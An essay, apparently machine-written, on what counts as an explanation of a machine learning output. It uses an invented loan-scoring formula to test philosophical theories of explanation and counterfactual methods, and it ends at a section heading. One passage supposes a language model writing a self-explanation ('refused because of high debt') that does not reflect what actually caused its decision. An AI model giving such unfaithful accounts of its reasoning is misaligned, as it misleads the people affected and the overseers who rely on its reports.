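# What Counts as an Explanation of a Machine Learning Output

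## What is there to explain in a model's output?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops and studies ways to explain AI systems. It took shape after 2016, when the American defence research agency DARPA began funding work on systems too opaque for their users to follow, as Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues recount in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). Most of these systems are machine learning models. Banks use them to score loan applicants and hospitals use them to flag scans, and the people affected often ask why a model produced a particular output. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, has clauses on explaining the logic of automated decisions, though legal scholars disagree about how far they reach.

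A trained model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write it as b(x) = ŷ, where x is a record of features, such as an applicant's income and debt, and ŷ is the output, such as a category or a number. (A language model's output is a stretch of text.) A separate procedure, the learner, produces b from past records with known outcomes, so no programmer writes b directly.

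*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts of the procedure for training a neural network. The first is the architecture, a fixed arrangement of simple operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. The others are a dataset, an objective that measures how well the network does on the dataset, and a learning rule that adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve that measure.

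### A loan model

Take an invented lender whose model uses three facts about each applicant, with money in thousands:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt, plus 10 if employed for two years or more

The lender approves applications that score 50 or more, sends those that score 40 to 49 to a human reviewer, and refuses those that score below 40. Ana has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and one year in her job. She scores 60 − 30 = 30, so the lender refuses her. Ben has the same income and has also been in his job for one year, but his debt is only 3. He scores 60 − 9 = 51, so the lender approves his loan.

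Applicants would not normally see a rule like this, and nobody could write the rule for most modern models on one line. This example uses a visible rule in place of a hidden one so that anyone can check a proposed explanation against what the model does.

### Why the parameters are not enough

A model can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex for any human to comprehend. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) takes this distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but does not make the model any less complex.

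Simon and colleagues write that nothing is hidden in training. An experimenter can record every parameter and intermediate value, but training is still hard to understand because so many parts interact. The same holds for a single output. An engineer could print out every multiplication a large network performs between receiving an application form and producing a refusal, and the printout would be accurate and complete but wouldn't help the applicant. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to how people make these systems, specifying how a model learns but not what it learns.

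Sokol and Flach give the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no tests. Anyone who knows how to read a shallow tree can follow a case from top to bottom. When the tree is large enough, many readers can no longer reason about it, even though every branch is still visible. An algorithm can then help by searching the tree for them, for instance by finding a neighbouring branch that ends in a different outcome and reporting the test that separates the two.

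Researchers disagree about whether the giant printout is a bad explanation or no explanation at all. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) allows that the full model and its training data might be a complete explanation, though one that no human could comprehend. Sokol and Flach hold that information explains nothing unless it produces understanding. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, go further and count the parameters among the things that need explaining.

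### Explanandum and explanans

XAI has borrowed philosophers' names for the parts of an explanation. The explanandum is the thing to be explained, and the explanans (plural explanantia) is the information offered to explain it. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) adds a third part, the link between the two. Theories of scientific explanation differ mainly over what that link has to be.

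Freiesleben and König say the link people want is usually causal, meaning that the thing cited as an explanation makes a difference to the thing being explained. Ana's debt makes a difference to her score because each thousand she owes changes it by three points. Suppose the lender also refuses most applicants from her street because most of them owe a lot. Her address is then correlated with refusal but makes no difference to it, because the formula doesn't use addresses.

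Explanations in science must also satisfy factivity, which means that both explanans and explanandum must be true. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) describes this as an essential feature of scientific explanation. "Ben was refused because of his debt" fails on the explanandum, since Ben got his loan. Faithfulness is a separate property that comes in degrees. It is how closely an explanation matches the way the model produces its outputs. Someone might tell Ana that the lender refused her because her debt is a third of her income. The debt figure is correct and the lender did refuse her, but the model never computes that ratio, so the remark is unfaithful as an account of the model.

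An explanation also has an audience, the person or group it is for. An explanation of the same refusal could be for Ana, the lender's engineers or a regulator.

### Four things one might want explained

Ana's question is about one output, so its answer is a local explanation. The explanandum, or thing to be explained, could be either her score or the refusal. Explaining why she scored exactly 30 requires every term in the formula, while explaining the refusal only requires showing why the sum stayed below 40. Ana probably also has an alternative outcome in mind, called a foil, such as approval.

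An auditor is more likely to ask how the model behaves in general, which calls for a global explanation. In the loan model, each extra thousand of debt lowers the score by three points, and an applicant needs another 1,500 of income to offset that. This holds for every applicant, not only Ana. Guidotti and colleagues treat local and global explanation as separate technical problems, which they call outcome explanation and model explanation. With a formula this simple, substituting an applicant's figures into the global explanation gives the local one. If the effect of debt depended on fifty other features, any short general statement about the model would probably be wrong for at least one applicant.

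We can also ask why training produced this model, for example why debt carries a weight of −3 and not −1. The answer depends on the lender's past loans and the learning procedure, so it can't be found in Ana's form. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the study of training, think this is the question a science of AI should ask. They grant that explaining why a model gave a certain output on a certain input is useful for purposes such as product assurance and legal compliance, but they consider it scientifically limited.

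DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI, drew mostly white men when asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. This changed the pictures but did not remove the bias the model had learned in training.

"Why did training produce this?" can itself mean more than one thing. Data attribution is the attempt to find the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Biderman and colleagues point out that some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained again, while others hold the actual training run fixed and estimate how each example affected this particular model. Papers often confuse the two. Data attribution would be of little use to Ana, who wants to know about her application, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator who suspects that the model has learned from decades of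 discriminatory lending.

Finally, someone may want to know about the world, such as why people with large debts fail to repay. Freiesleben and König distinguish the model's prediction from the real quantity it predicts, and they blame a good deal of confusion in XAI on papers that don't say which one they are explaining. Afroogh and colleagues write that XAI explains the model by default, but readers think it explains the world.

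Afroogh and colleagues use a loan model to show how people can mistake a feature's importance to a model for a fact about the world. Age may have no relation to default and still matter to the model, because the model uses it to correct other features. Suppose income rises with age for reasons that have nothing to do with repayment. A model can then use age to subtract that part of income and keep the part that predicts repayment. A method that ranks features by importance will correctly rank age high, but anyone who concludes that older or younger people are worse borrowers will be mistaken. Afroogh and colleagues concede that much explainable AI research never set out to explain the world, but they object that its promoters offer it to doctors and other experts, who will naturally read "important factor" as a claim about patients or borrowers.

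### What explanation methods deliver

Most XAI methods are post-hoc, meaning a separate step produces the explanation after training. The alternative is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation, as the loan formula does for anyone who can see it.

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each input contributed to an output. With zero as the baseline, Ana's income contributed +60, her debt −30 and her employment nothing. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. With an income of 40, Ana would have scored 50 and got the loan. A rule gives conditions under which an output follows. In this model, for example, nobody with an income of 30 or less and a debt of 10 or more gets automatic approval, however long they have been in work.

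A surrogate model is a simpler model built to imitate a complex one, and researchers grade it by how often the two models' outputs match. The rule "approve anyone who owes less than 5 and refuse everyone else" matches the lender's model on both Ana and Ben. It fails on an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10, whom the rule would refuse but the lender's model would score at least 90. Example-based methods present cases instead of formulas, such as a typical refused applicant or the past loans that most influenced the model.

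Descriptions of internal mechanisms come mainly from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the representations and computations inside neural networks. For the loan model, such a description is short (multiply, subtract, compare with a threshold), but producing one for a large network can take a research team months. A self-explanation is a language model's written account of why it gave an answer. If the lender used a language model to read the forms, the model could add "refused because of high debt" to its decision whether or not debt caused the refusal.

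Designers sort this variety with typologies, which divide explanations into kinds along stated dimensions. But the kind of thing that does the explaining (the explanans) does not determine what is being explained (the explanandum). A surrogate model, for example, can imitate the original model on all inputs or only on inputs similar to one applicant's.

### Definitions in use

Guidotti and colleagues reviewed the methods available by 2018 and concluded that "there is no agreement on what an explanation is". Some papers offered a set of rules, others a decision tree or a prototype, and all of them called the result an explanation. Guidotti and colleagues define an explanation as an "interface" between humans and a decision maker that is both an accurate proxy for the decision maker and comprehensible to humans. This leaves open how accurate the proxy must be and which humans must be able to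 understand it. The surrogate about owing less than 5 is easy for anyone to understand and correct for both applicants, but the definition gives no way to tell whether that is enough.

Palacio and colleagues collected a table of definitions from the literature. One of them, from Grégoire Montavon and colleagues in 2018, defines an explanation as a "collection of features of the interpretable domain" that contributed to a decision. This is much more specific and suits feature attributions well, but it leaves open what a contribution is measured from. Ana's income added 60 points if we count from zero, but subtracted 20 if we compare her with an applicant who earns 40. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) calls this kind of definition unnecessarily narrow, since people often demand more of an explanation than a collection of features; Ana, for example, might reasonably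 want to know what to change.

Sokol and Flach define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding", which rules out the printout of a million multiplications. The definition doesn't say whether the insights have to be true, and a person can feel enlightened by a mistake. Suppose Ana believes that the lender looks at debt as a share of income. Sokol and Flach would test her understanding by questioning her, and they could expose the error by asking what happens to someone with twice her income and twice her debt. Ana would answer that nothing changes, because the ratio is the same. In fact the score doubles to 60 and the lender approves. The definition is only as strict as the test used with it, since Ana would have passed a quiz that left out that question.

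*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) defines an explanation of a model M as "a representation of M in a language L" made for a particular audience and purpose. Oddly, an inaccurate representation still counts as an explanation, because accuracy is required only in the next definition, of an explainable model. Since M is a whole model, it is also unclear how the definition applies to a question about why one applicant was refused.

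Other definitions are circular. Sokol and Flach quote examples such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it", which leaves "interpret" undefined.

Newer definitions mostly add details to specify, such as the audience. *GFGE* (2026) defines the explainability of a result as the capacity to construct an account of an output for a specified question and audience, and warns that this doesn't guarantee fidelity. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compare four earlier definitions and combine them into one, in which an explanation is a piece of information that helps a representative member of a target group understand an explanandum, in a context and with a goal. These additions are useful because anyone who offers an explanation must then say what it explains and whom it is for. They don't by themselves rule out false explanations, and Leue and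 colleagues propose adding correctness to the definition.

Some of this disagreement is only apparent. A person who defines an explanation as an approximation of a complex model and a person who defines it as a list of contributing features may be trying to explain different things. But people do disagree about whether an explanation must be true and whether anybody has to understand it.

Little had changed eight years after the complaint by Guidotti and colleagues. In *Position*, a paper on the foundations of XAI, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but 11% formally defined what the explanations were meant to achieve. The researchers checked only 25 of the answers by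 hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between them is too wide for this to matter much.

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that XAI cannot put off definitions the way deep learning put off theory. Deep learning had a clear signal of progress without a theory, because predictions measurably improved, and XAI has no such signal. Freiesleben and König give another reason to do the conceptual work early. The space of possible "explanations" is unlimited, so experiments with human subjects cannot search it without some prior idea of what would count. Both arguments seem right, at least for methods that claim to explain something to somebody. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend starting with philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, where the question of what constitutes an explanation is much older than machine learning.

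## Do theories of scientific explanation fit machine learning?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what makes something an explanation, mostly using examples like planetary orbits, flagpoles and billiard balls. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) think that XAI has been reinventing this work, and not very well. They argue that four of the best-known theories apply to neural networks as they would to anything else in science. If they are right, explanations of neural networks already exist, even if nobody can understand them. Ana's refusal is a convenient test because her lender's model is simple enough for all four kinds of explanation to fit on a page.

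### Four explanations of one refusal

The oldest of the four is the deductive-nomological theory ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"), which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. On this theory an explanation is an argument. Its premises are general laws and particular facts, all of them true, and its conclusion describes the thing to be explained. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), adds that the conclusion must not follow if one takes the laws away. For Ana the argument goes like this:

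- Law: every application scores 2 × income − 3 × debt, plus 10 for two years or more in the job.
- Law: the lender refuses every application that scores below 40.
- Facts: Ana has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and one year in her job.
- Conclusion: the lender refuses Ana.

Hempel thought that an argument like this explains an event by showing that it was to be expected. Anyone who had the two laws and Ana's form could have predicted her letter. Explanations from early AI systems had much the same structure. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) gives the example of MYCIN, a program that applied explicit rules to help doctors choose antimicrobial drugs. A doctor could ask how MYCIN had reached its advice, and it would show the rules it had used.

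Many generalisations hold only most of the time, and Hempel added the inductive-statistical theory to cover them. For example, a patient recovers from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin and most people who take it recover. The premises make the conclusion highly probable without guaranteeing it. Suppose 90% of the applicants with Ana's income and debt have been in their jobs for less than two years. The lender refuses these applicants and sends the other 10%, who score 40, to a human reviewer. An inductive-statistical explanation of Ana's refusal would cite her income, her debt and the 90% figure. It would be a poor explanation, because nothing in the lender's model happens by chance and the 90% only describes the mix of people who apply. Once someone looks up how long Ana has been in her job, they can use the deductive argument instead of the percentage.

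In Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical theory, from 1984, explaining an event means tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it, rather than constructing an argument. Salmon counts a process as causal if it can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball, but a distortion at one spot in the ball's shadow doesn't travel with the shadow. For Ana, a causal-mechanical explanation would follow her figures from the form to the keyboard, through electrical states in the lender's computer, and out to the printer. A typing error would act as a mark. If a clerk entered her income as 40, the error would persist through every later step and the letter would offer her the loan.

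The new mechanist theories come mostly from philosophers who study biology. On these theories, to explain a phenomenon is to describe the entities and activities that regularly produce it, as a textbook does when it shows how ribosomes and messenger RNA make a protein. In the lender's system, the entities are the applicant's figures, the weights and the cut-offs, and the activities are multiplying, adding and comparing. A mechanist has to decide how much detail to include. Biologists leave particle physics out of their accounts of protein synthesis, and Erasmus and colleagues would describe a network's nodes and layers but not the circuits.

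### The flagpole and its shadow

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out a well-known reason to doubt that deduction from laws is enough for an explanation. We can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines. With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the calculation seems to explain the shadow's length. We can also calculate the pole's height from the length of the shadow, using the same angle and the same fact about light. Both arguments meet Hempel's conditions, but nobody thinks the shadow explains the height of the pole.

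The same thing happens with the loan formula. Ana has a score of 30, an income of 30 and one year in her job. The formula then gives 30 = 60 − 3 × debt, so her debt must be 10. This argument is valid and uses a true law, but it does not explain why Ana owes money.

Irrelevant facts cause a similar problem. In an example of Salmon's, John Jones regularly takes birth control pills, and no man who does so becomes pregnant. It follows that Jones doesn't become pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason. Similarly, the lender refuses everyone with Ana's figures who applies on a Tuesday. If Ana applied on a Tuesday, her refusal follows, even though the day had nothing to do with it.

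The obvious diagnosis is that these arguments don't cite causes. The pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. Hempel would not have found this very illuminating, since he wanted to analyse causation in terms of laws. But if the diagnosis is correct, something in a machine learning model can explain an output only if it is a cause, and philosophers disagree about whether anything in a model is.

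### Does complexity stop an explanation from being one?

Erasmus and colleagues discuss a neural network with 18 layers that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms, a more realistic model than the lender's. Its developers trained it on 41,479 images, and in clinical use its grades on a four-category scale matched experts' grades 90% of the time. A deductive-nomological explanation of one grade would list every weight and connection in the network, along with the numbers that encode the image, and derive the grade from them.

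Erasmus and colleagues argue that such a list is an explanation even though nobody could take it in. Suppose that a conclusion follows from a law and some facts, and that someone replaces the law with a hundred smaller laws that jointly entail it. The premises are harder to read, but they are still true, they still include laws, and the conclusion still follows from them. The same goes for the other theories, since a causal history with more processes in it is still a causal history and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that added complexity does not stop something from being an explanation, and they call this the indefeasibility thesis. They accept that complexity damages understanding, which depends partly on the person. People in the field often say that more accurate models are less explainable, but on this view they should say "less understandable".

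The thesis is plausible but conditional. If something is an explanation, it remains one when someone adds true and relevant detail. This doesn't establish that the short version was an explanation in the first place, and the flagpole example shows that an argument can meet Hempel's conditions and explain nothing. Erasmus and colleagues know about such counterexamples and grant that a causal theory might handle them better. They don't adopt one because they think the leading candidate brings in considerations about how deep or satisfying an explanation is.

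The full list of weights runs in the right direction, from image to grade, but it includes irrelevant information. In networks of this type, many units output zero for any particular image, so the weights on the connections out of those units make no difference to the result. Erasmus and colleagues say that irrelevant premises make a deductive explanation worse but don't stop it from being an explanation. Their position is consistent, but it means that John Jones taking birth control pills would also count as an explanation of why he did not become pregnant.

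Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that they left out a theory on which complexity does matter. According to Philip Kitcher's unificationist theory, science explains by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Newton's mechanics is a model case because a handful of laws covers planets, tides and projectiles. The mammogram network does badly by this standard, because deriving its outputs requires an enormous number of weights as premises, and the conclusions are all about breast tissue. Prasetya concludes that such networks are explainable on the other four theories but not on Kitcher's.

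Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that an unimpressive explanation is still an explanation. They add that we should look for unification in a whole theory, and that methods such as gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, apply to many networks. Their first reply works only if a derivation can count as an explanation when a more unifying set of derivations is available, which a strict follower of Kitcher could deny. The second seems to address a different question, because a general theory of how networks learn might be highly unified and still leave one mammogram's grade to be derived from millions of separate numbers.

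### Trivial or false?

Páez rejects the whole project in *Axe the X in XAI*, arguing that the claim that opaque models are scientifically explainable is "either trivial or false". It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, since something produced every output. Erasmus and colleagues don't want that reading either, because people who ask for explainable AI want an account that somebody can give. The nontrivial claim is that it's always possible to write a true account of where an output came from, which Páez thinks is false.

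Páez argues that a list of weights is not a law. Hempel said that no law can be equivalent to a finite list of particular facts, and "the first weight is 2, the second is −3" is such a list. The list is not a law, but the weights also specify a general rule, which gives a score to every possible applicant, including people who will never apply. Hempel also took a test from Nelson Goodman, that laws support claims about what would have happened if things had been different. His example of a generalisation that fails is "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which gives no reason to think that somebody else would have been bald if he had joined. The lender's formula passes, because it supports the claim that Ana would have scored 51 with a debt of 3.

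It would still be odd to call the formula a law of nature, since it describes one company's product, which the company could change at any time. But Hempel accepted that a generalisation can explain even if it refers to a particular thing, as Galileo's law of free fall refers to the Earth. Other sciences also rely on generalisations that are narrow or have exceptions, such as Mendel's law of segregation in genetics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers count these as laws, while others think they explain without being laws. Rejecting a model's rule as an explanation because it isn't a proper law would also mean rejecting many explanations in biology and economics.

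Páez also argues that the four theories explain single facts, so none of them can provide a global explanation of a model. This isn't true of the deductive-nomological theory. Hempel discusses the explanation of regularities at some length, and his examples include deriving Galileo's law, approximately, from Newton's. Similarly, the lender's formula entails the general fact that each extra thousand of debt lowers an applicant's score by three points. Páez does have one good piece of evidence. In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim confined their theory to particular events because the explanation of laws raised problems they couldn't solve. For example, Kepler's laws follow from Kepler's laws together with Boyle's law about gases, but this derivation explains nothing. So the theory lacks a way to tell which derivations of a regularity explain it, though it still allows that some do. Páez's objection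 is stronger against the causal-mechanical theory, since Salmon was mainly trying to explain particular events.

### Can anyone verify the weights?

The remaining argument would be decisive if it worked. An explanation has to be true, and Páez holds that nobody can establish that an account of a neural network's output is true. The reason is that deep networks generally aren't identifiable. Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would rule out all but one setting of its parameters, but training a deep network can arrive at a huge number of different settings that perform about equally well. Páez concludes that nobody can verify which of the equivalent models produced a given output.

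A very small network is enough to test this. Without the employment bonus, the lender's network could have two intermediate units. In one arrangement, unit A computes 2 × income, unit B computes 3 × debt, and the network subtracts B from A. In another, A computes 3 × debt, B computes 2 × income, and the network subtracts A from B. Both arrangements give every applicant the same score, so no number of loan records could show which one the training had produced.

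But the lender's engineers don't have to infer what unit A does from loan records, because they can open the file that holds the network and look. Identifiability concerns what can be inferred from data, so it doesn't limit what they can learn by reading the file. Anyone who has the file has direct access to the network's hidden layers, though Páez says that there is no such access. A developer who keeps the file and the input can write out a true account of the computation and check it by running the computation again.

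Some of the argument still holds for people outside the company. Ana can't open the file, and neither can an auditor who is only allowed to submit test applications. This hardly matters for the two swapped networks, since they give the same result for every applicant. It matters more when two models are about equally accurate overall but give different results for individuals, a case that Páez conflates with strict equivalence. If one model would refuse Ana and the other would approve her, somebody has to establish which one the lender used. That's a serious practical problem, but good records and a regulator with the right to inspect them could solve it.

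Access to the file helps less with higher-level descriptions. Suppose an engineer reports that some unit in a large network "detects financial stress". The file contains no such label. The unit might respond to several unrelated things, and another engineer might describe the same weights differently. Claims like this can easily be false, but they are also the ones people have some hope of following. Páez also complains that nobody can make sense of how the input features relate to the parameters of an opaque model. This seems to me the strongest part of the case, but it's a complaint about understanding, and Erasmus and colleagues had already conceded that complexity harms understanding. Páez would prefer the field to give up the word "explanation" and talk about understanding instead.

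### Mathematics or machinery?

Páez rejects the causal-mechanical and new mechanist theories for a different reason: networks contain no real causes. Only numbers pass between nodes, so talk of signals and interactions is an analogy. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, also denies that models contain causes, but thinks they still have explanations of the kind found in mathematics.

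Buijsman gives two reasons for treating a model as an abstract object. One is that a trained model is a mathematical function, and many explanation methods work directly on that function, for instance by calculating how steeply the output changes with each input. The other is that models are software, and a program is distinct from any run of it, because a run can go wrong and the program determines what counts as going wrong. Buijsman therefore holds that, strictly speaking, the model has no causes in it, even though the computer chip running it does.

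Buijsman replaces causation with counterfactual dependence, meaning that if one thing had been different, another would have been too. In this sense, Ana's score depends on her debt, and the lender's formula depends on the past loans used in training. Counterfactuals are awkward in mathematics because 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Buijsman borrows a solution from Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, who evaluate such statements by considering both possible and impossible situations and asking which are most similar to the supposition. Most questions about inputs don't seem to need this, since Ana might well have owed less, and one only has to put the smaller figure into the formula. Buijsman also argues that changes to a model's inputs or training data can meet all the conditions that the philosopher James Woodward sets for an intervention on a cause, once the word "cause" is removed.

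The flagpole problem then returns, because equations have no direction. Tools that produce counterfactual explanations work back from the output an applicant wants, which gives true counterfactuals running from output to input. One response is that an output usually doesn't determine the input, since many combinations of income and debt score 30. Buijsman, following Marc Lange, doubts that this is enough. If we fix the other details, such as Ana's income and employment, only a debt of 10 gives that score.

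Buijsman's own answer is that programs run in a fixed order. The computer needs Ana's figures before it can calculate her score. Changing her debt changes the score, but overwriting the score in memory halfway through the run doesn't change the debt. Likewise, sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens its shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow doesn't change the pole.

This gives the right verdicts, but it's awkward for a non-causal theory to rely on it. Buijsman even suggests that one could rely on the direction of causation in actual runs "and be done with it". A defender could reasonably reply that the order of the steps is already part of the program before any computer runs it. But then a model has to be more than a function, because a function pairs inputs with outputs and has no first or last step. So only Buijsman's second reason, about software, supplies the order that the theory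 needs.

Some explanations in machine learning really do seem to have nothing to do with causes. Buijsman describes these as explanations by constraint, a term from Lange, in which a mathematical fact rules out every alternative. The best example concerns fairness. Suppose a lender wants its model to treat two groups alike in three ways: the same share of applicants approved, the same share approved among those who would repay, and the same share refused among those who wouldn't. Let p be the share of a group that would repay. If the lender approves a fraction t of the people who would repay and a fraction f of the people who wouldn't, its approval rate for the group is

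tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

Say that 80% of one group and 50% of the other would repay, and that t is 0.9 and f is 0.1 for both. The lender then approves 74% of the first group and 50% of the second. It can only make the rates equal, while keeping t and f the same for both groups, by setting t equal to f, and then it approves bad risks as often as good ones. (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, whose 2016 theorem Buijsman cites, used a different first condition, about whether risk estimates are accurate within each group, but the conflict is of the same kind.)

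If a regulator asks why the lender's model fails one of these tests when it passes the other two, the answer is algebraic. No useful model could have passed all three, so nothing that happened during training or on the chip is relevant. Buijsman admits that the order of execution can't give these explanations their direction, and accepts that it may come from different sources in different cases.

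Ana's letter, by contrast, is an event that happened on a particular day. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, recommends saying both which part of machine learning needs explaining and which part does the explaining, which helps separate two questions here. "Why does this formula give 30 for these figures?" is about mathematics, while "Why did Ana get a refusal?" is about something a computer did. Usually the two answers agree, but if a hardware fault corrupted Ben's score, he could be refused despite his 51. The formula couldn't explain his letter, since according to the formula he should have got the loan. Buijsman could fairly reply that this proves the model and the run are different things, but Ben was asking about the run.

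Páez doubts that the hardware could help, because nobody could match the physical events in a computer to the network's mathematical operations, and because each run uses different physical parts. The first point looks wrong. Engineers build computers so that certain physical states stand for certain numbers, and programmers routinely read those numbers during a run. The second point doesn't rule out a causal explanation of Ana's refusal, which came from a single run on particular parts. A causal explanation also doesn't have to mention voltages, since "The clerk entered a debt of 10" cites a cause.

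A factor can also cause an output that does not counterfactually depend on it. McDonnell (2023), in *The Philosophy of X in XAI*, imagines a system that rejects a loan applicant because of a short employment contract, but would have rejected the same applicant anyway because of ethnicity. A longer contract would not have changed the outcome, so the rejection doesn't depend on the contract, even though the contract led to it. Suppose this program checks contracts first and stops as soon as it finds a reason to reject. A second program could make the same two checks in the opposite order. Both programs would give every applicant the same decision, so statements about what a different input would have produced cannot distinguish them. To find out whether the contract or the applicant's ethnicity led to the rejection, an investigator would have to examine the steps the program took.

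## Is it enough to say what would have changed the output?

Ana wants to know why she didn't get the loan, and may not care in what order a program makes its checks. "With an income of 40 you would have got it" sounds like an answer, and many XAI tools produce this kind of sentence. People disagree about whether the sentence explains why she was refused or is only a clue to the explanation, mostly because they disagree about whether an explanation needs a general rule.

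### The nearest approval

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines counterfactual explanations in a way that later work builds on. Such an explanation states the score a person got and the values of some variables that led to it. It also gives other values for those variables that would have led to a different score, with every other variable unchanged. Ideally, the new values differ as little as possible from the old ones. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it denied the loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

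The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers think that you know something only if you would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues turn this into a claim about reasons for belief, that q explains why S believes p if S would not believe p without q. If someone trusts a colleague because the colleague is a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust, even though it has nothing to do with being trustworthy. Similarly, Ana's income can explain the lender's output whether or not income predicts repayment.

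To find a counterfactual, a computer holds the model f fixed and searches for an input x′ that makes this quantity small:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The search raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies (its median distance from its median), then adding up the results. This tends to give answers that change only one or two variables.

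Ana can reach 50 points by earning 10 more or owing about 6.7 less. Suppose applicants' incomes typically lie 10 from the median and their debts 4. The change in income then has a distance of 1 and the change in debt a distance of about 1.7, so the tool reports the change in income. If the other applicants' debts typically lay 8 from the median, the change in debt would have a distance of about 0.8, and the tool would report that instead, even though Ana's finances and the formula were the same.

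Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, put the definition in terms of sets. For a model h and a person's actual input x, the set of contrastive explanations is

E = {x′ in P : h(x′) ≠ h(x)}

where P contains only plausible inputs. The nearest member of E is the one a tool would normally report. Without P, Ana's explanations would include an income of 5 and a debt of −14, which scores 52. Plausibility can mean that each value lies in a permitted range, that the whole profile resembles common ones in the data, or that it matches a real or typical case. One can also require a particular output. Otherwise two years in her job would do for Ana, since that gets her 40 points and a human reviewer, but not a loan.

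An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows that these statements can reveal bias in a model. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce biased models. They then searched for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With a poorly chosen distance, the search returned nonsense, such as a grade-point average of 8.4 for a student who had 2.7. With the distance described above, the answers were sensible and showed that race affected the predictions. For example, a black student with an exam score of 28 would have got an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 and been white.

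A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the model's output depends on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the things the output depends on.

### Woodward's conditions

James Woodward's theory, from *Making Things Happen* (2003), also relies on what would have happened, but it requires more. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, presents it to computer scientists as one of three philosophical accounts of explanation they could aim to satisfy. It is called manipulationism or interventionism because it identifies causes by what happens when they are manipulated.

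An intervention on Ana's debt with respect to her score has to meet four conditions:

- It changes the debt figure.
- While it acts, it alone fixes the figure, so that her borrowing and repayments stop making a difference to it.
- It affects the score only by way of the debt.
- It is statistically independent of anything else that affects the score by another route.

An engineer who tosses a coin to choose applications and then enters a new debt figure on them meets all four conditions. If Ana pays off her debt by taking a second job, she breaks the third condition because her income also rises. An engineer who changes the debt only on high earners' applications breaks the fourth.

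According to Woodward, an explanation of why a variable Y has the value y has two parts: a generalisation G that relates changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. These explain Y's value, at least minimally, if they meet three conditions. Both parts, and the statement that Y has the value y, must be true or nearly so. G must give the value y when an intervention sets X to x. And there must be some intervention that sets X to a different value for which G correctly gives a different value of Y.

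For Ana, G could be "applicants with less than two years in their job score 2 × income − 3 × debt". With her income of 30 and debt of 10, G gives a score of 30, which is correct. With a debt of 3 instead, G gives 51, a different score that is also correct. One such alternative is enough to meet Woodward's minimum. A counterfactual explanation supplies the actual case and the alternative but leaves out G. Buijsman makes this point about tools called "counterfactual", which present one case with a different outcome, whereas Woodward requires a generalisation that covers the actual case and others.

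Buijsman also adapts the definition to a black box b. An explanation of the output b(X₁) is a generalisation G that matches b at the actual input X₁, within a tolerance δ, and also at some other input X₂ where b gives a different output. "Cause" here refers only to how inputs determine outputs inside the algorithm. If a program calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the length of a shadow explains the program's output, even though it doesn't explain the pole's actual height.

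If the tolerance in Buijsman's definition is too large, a rule can meet the definition without identifying anything that makes a difference to the output. Ana scores 30 and Ben scores 51. With a tolerance of 11, the rule "everyone scores 40" matches both scores. Woodward's version excludes this rule because it requires G to give a different value in the second case. Keeping the tolerance below half the gap between the two outputs would fix Buijsman's definition.

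### A colleague with the same income

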